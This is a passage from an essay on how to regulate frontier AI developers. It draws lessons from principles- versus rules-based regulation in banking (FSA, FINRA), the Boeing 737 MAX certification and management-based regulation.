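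Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Principles versus rules based standards* (2024) found that accounting quality improved after the United States adopted a more principles-based revenue standard. But Accounting Today's *Earnings Management Just as Bad under IFRS as US GAAP* reports that a survey of 616 financial officers found about the same amount of earnings management under international and American standards. Asian and European companies tended to adjust their accounts, while American companies more often changed the business itself, for instance by delaying spending. Exact rules may therefore change how companies pursue a target without making them pursue it less.

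Specific instructions did better in a different kind of experiment. Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018), in *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance*, asked people to edit a document. The eight versions of the task combined general or detailed instructions, a reference to good faith or none, and monitoring or none. Detailed instructions improved the editing, because participants needed to know what a good edit involved. The researchers had expected detailed instructions with monitoring to produce more compliance but worse work.

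The editors lacked information, whereas the accountants knew exactly what each choice would do for the company. Specific rules should therefore help most when a company wants to comply but doesn't know how, which might be true of a new developer. The leading developers are more like the accountants, because they have plenty of expertise and strong commercial reasons to release models. For them, the best experimental case for principles depends on having a competent outsider who can reject their judgment.

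### Britain's principles and its supervisors

British banking shows what can happen when that outsider is inattentive. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated banks until 2013, had eleven broad principles for businesses, including duties to manage risks responsibly and keep adequate financial resources. It also had thousands of pages of rules, but in the years before the financial crisis it promoted relying more on principles. In September 2007, customers lined up to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, in the first run on a British bank in more than a century. A year later the government had to rescue the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS).

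The FSA's internal auditors reviewed Northern Rock in 2008 and mostly blamed supervision. Supervisors had too little contact with the bank, allowed 36 months between full assessments, and had no program for reducing its risks. Their managers did not oversee them properly. Northern Rock depended heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets, and nobody at the FSA pressed the bank hard enough on what would happen if that borrowing stopped.

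The Turner Review, which the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, published in March 2009, found a deeper problem in officials' assumptions that markets would largely correct themselves and that a bank's own managers were better placed to judge its risks. Supervisors therefore concentrated on whether a bank had suitable committees, processes and reporting lines, and paid too little attention to whether its business was dangerous. In the terms used for AI audits, the first kind of check is procedural and the second is substantive.

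Vague duties were not the main cause. Turner also blamed international capital rules, which set exact formulas but let banks hold far too little capital against trading losses. Large banks also failed in the United States, where regulators relied more on detailed rules. After the crisis, Britain kept its principles and supervised companies more intensively. In 2023, the FSA's successor added a twelfth principle, which requires companies to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

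The FSA's 2011 report on RBS shows how a broad duty can fail in enforcement. The bank's leaders made disastrous decisions, including buying much of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO as the crisis began, but the FSA did not think it could win a case against them. A bad business judgment was not itself a violation, so the FSA would have had to show that the decision fell outside what a reasonable person in the same position might have done. A prosecutor would face the same difficulty with a developer that released a dangerous model after testing it and discussing the results.

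Britain also provides the strongest example of a principle restraining companies when rules did not. For years, banks sold borrowers insurance meant to cover loan payments if they became ill or lost their jobs. Many buyers could never have made a claim, and some did not know they had bought it. When the FSA demanded that banks review past sales against its general principles, including the duty to treat customers fairly, the banks went to court. They argued that because the FSA had written specific rules for these sales, it could not use a broad principle to ask for more. The High Court rejected that argument in 2011, and banks eventually paid customers about £38 billion.

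With rules alone, a bank that found a gap in the sales requirements could have kept the money. The principle closed gaps that the FSA had not foreseen, because the FSA was willing to enforce it and a court agreed with the FSA's reading. The case shows that a broad duty can be enforced, contrary to the usual view. Still, the banks had been selling the insurance for years before they had to pay. Money can compensate a customer for a useless policy, but it would be a poor remedy for a pandemic that someone started with a model's help.

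A regulator of frontier AI could keep experts at each of the half a dozen leading developers, a large advantage over the FSA, which oversaw about 29,000 companies. It would also need experts on site more often. Bank supervisors could track loan losses, capital and borrowing from month to month, but nobody has an equivalent measure for loss of control. New models also appear every few months, so a 36-month gap between assessments could span several generations.

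### FINRA and the pressure to write rules

If a broad duty depends on constant supervision, one alternative is to have people from the industry write more detailed rules. FINRA, one of Google's models for FARO, does this for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA's rules have the force of law for them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, can add to or delete those rules.

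FINRA gives brokers both exact and broad duties. A broker must report certain violations and customer complaints within 30 days, and must also use "reasonable diligence" to find customers the best market for a trade. An industry-funded body can therefore write binding, specific rules. One reason it might want to enforce them, Thomas suggests, is that each rule burdens some members more than others, so some company will usually want its rivals to face scrutiny.

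That incentive disappears when all members profit from the same misconduct. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many leading stocks on the Nasdaq exchange hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. In 1996, the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had failed in its duty to police these dealers and had given them too much influence. The association agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on enforcement and to give the public more say in its governance.

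Government oversight eventually worked, but it started with two outsiders who could study published prices. If several AI developers all stopped running an expensive test, an outside researcher could not discover it in the same way, because the records are private.

FINRA's later record is also uneven. In 2009, a special committee examined why it had missed the frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford. Examiners had received warnings about Stanford but did not pursue them properly, partly because they thought his certificates of deposit fell outside their authority. The SEC also missed Madoff's fraud, so such failures are not limited to industry bodies. The Stanford case shows the danger of defining an examiner's authority too narrowly, which Google's proposed capability test might do by covering only weapons and hacking.

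FINRA can impose substantial penalties. In 2021, it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million for failures that included giving them false information. This was FINRA's largest penalty at the time, and the fine alone was about 6 percent of Robinhood's revenue for the previous year. For an AI developer with $50 billion in revenue, the same share would be $3 billion, or 3,000 times the maximum fine for a first violation of California's law.

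FINRA's model would be harder to apply to AI. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was a national security asset. An examination of a frontier model could produce instructions for a cyberattack, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a major target for spies. Evaluators also depend on developers for access, which companies now grant one release at a time under confidentiality agreements, whereas brokerage firms can't refuse a FINRA examination.

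FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, but Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a public majority is enough, since public governors can develop their own conflicts of interest. They would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but use only funding from neutral sources for the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Because measurement is immature, they would also have the body certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on a particular day. That makes sense for systems that change constantly, but it carries the risk that Turner identified in Britain, where supervisors examined processes and overlooked the danger in the business itself.

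The small number of developers creates another difficulty. No single broker can dominate a body with thousands of members, but each of five AI companies would have considerable influence, and their staff would know one another. Cooperation could also break competition law. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article that favors industry self-regulation, identifies antitrust as the main legal limit on it. Developers that agree not to release models until they pass a test are agreeing to restrict what they sell, so they would need a clear legal basis.

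### Boeing's staff and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators depend even more on industry expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX while Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor led the plane's software to conclude that the nose was too high. A system called MCAS then pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

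The FAA already had a numerical safety threshold, which frontier AI lacks. Under its guidance, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault should be able to cause one. For a "major" failure, which is much less severe, the limit is about once in 100,000 hours. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 planes that each fly 3,000 hours a year, these limits would allow one catastrophic failure about every 333 years and about 30 major failures a year.

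The limit that applied to MCAS therefore depended on how severe Boeing judged a failure to be. Its engineers did not classify an unintended activation as catastrophic, partly because they assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within seconds. As a result, the strictest limit did not apply, and the design could rely on one sensor at a time. The exact limits gave little protection because Boeing's own judgment determined which one applied.

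A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had described the result as catastrophic. Several Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorized to act for it knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the authorized employees who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

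An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that Boeing's documents had described MCAS in fragments, so the FAA never assessed it as a whole. The House committee also criticized FAA managers for sometimes overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favor. The plane was unsafe even though the FAA considered it compliant with its detailed regulations.

In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules for aircraft manufacturers' employees who act on behalf of the FAA. The FAA must now approve each of these employees, and manufacturers must disclose critical safety information. Congress kept the system of delegation, so much of the expertise remains inside the companies.

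Frontier developers make a judgment much like Boeing's when they decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Under the state laws, their staff decide for the company rather than on behalf of a regulator, so they have even less outside supervision than Boeing's engineers had.

Replacing a developer's judgment with a numerical risk limit would be harder for AI than for aviation. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor fails from millions of hours of use, and investigators have studied crashes for a century. Nobody can calculate a model's chance of escaping control to within a factor of ten. Aviation regulators can also ground a plane after a crash, as the FAA did when it grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, starting three days after the second crash. A government can't recall a model once its developer has published the weights, and a single failure might do far more damage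 than a plane crash.

### Requiring companies to manage their own risks

Regulators in other industries have also struggled to measure safety, and some have responded by requiring companies to plan. *Management-Based Regulation* (Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, Law & Society Review, 2003) analyzes this approach and distinguishes three points at which a law can intervene, illustrated here with invented requirements.

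| What the law fixes | In food production | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The technology or method | Heat the product to a set temperature | Run a named test with safeguards switched off |
| The result | Keep bacteria below a set level | Keep the model's score below a set limit |
| The planning | Find where contamination could occur, then control and monitor it | Write a safety framework and follow it |

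Coglianese and Lazer argue that officials should generally regulate results when they can measure them. When they can't, officials can prescribe a method if they understand the work and companies are similar. Requiring companies to plan is most useful when results are hard to measure and companies differ too much for one method to suit them all. American food regulators, for example, require meat processors to identify hazards in their own production lines, because a sausage factory and a slaughterhouse have different hazards and inspectors can't test every piece of meat.

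The approach is also easy to evade. A company can write an impressive plan and not follow it, or plan carefully for the risks that cost it money and ignore those that mainly threaten other people. A meat processor that poisons customers will probably lose business, so its interests partly match the public's. Where the two differ, Coglianese and Lazer expect that officials will need to inspect both the plan and how the company carries it out, and be able to impose penalties. That oversight requires much of the expertise that officials were supposed to be able to do without when they required a plan.

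There is some evidence that planning duties can work. The economist Lori Bennear (2007) studied American states that required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. Factories under these laws cut their releases by about 30 percent more than other factories, although the effect lasted only about six years. Several of the laws did not require factories to carry out their plans. One likely explanation for the cuts is that managers who had to look for waste found savings they had missed. Factories also had to publish how many pounds of chemicals they released, so neighbors and officials could see whether a plan had worked.

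The state AI laws are mostly management-based. Frontier AI meets one of Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for this kind of regulation very well because its risks are so hard to measure. It meets the other less well because the few leading developers build similar models with similar methods, so officials could learn enough about them to prescribe some practices directly. Developers also have no public equivalent of the pollution figures, and much of the harm they might cause would fall on people who are not their customers.

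Weak evidence can be a reason for more rules. Chicago Booth's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting* summarizes a model by Pingyang Gao, Haresh Sapra and Hao Xue in which principles work best when the evidence about a company is strong. When it is weak, managers can manipulate it to support the conclusion they want, so auditors should rely on rules. Developers usually draw the opposite conclusion, that weak evidence about AI safety makes exact requirements premature.

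Both arguments are partly right because they concern different requirements. A law can't set a sensible numerical limit on a risk that nobody can measure, but it can specify exactly what evidence a developer must produce. It could require 30 days of outside testing with safeguards switched off, complete logs, and disclosure of every failed test. An evaluator could then judge the risk under a broad standard, and the developer would have less control over what the evaluator saw. The FAA needed that kind of disclosure rule in 2012, when Boeing's test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond.
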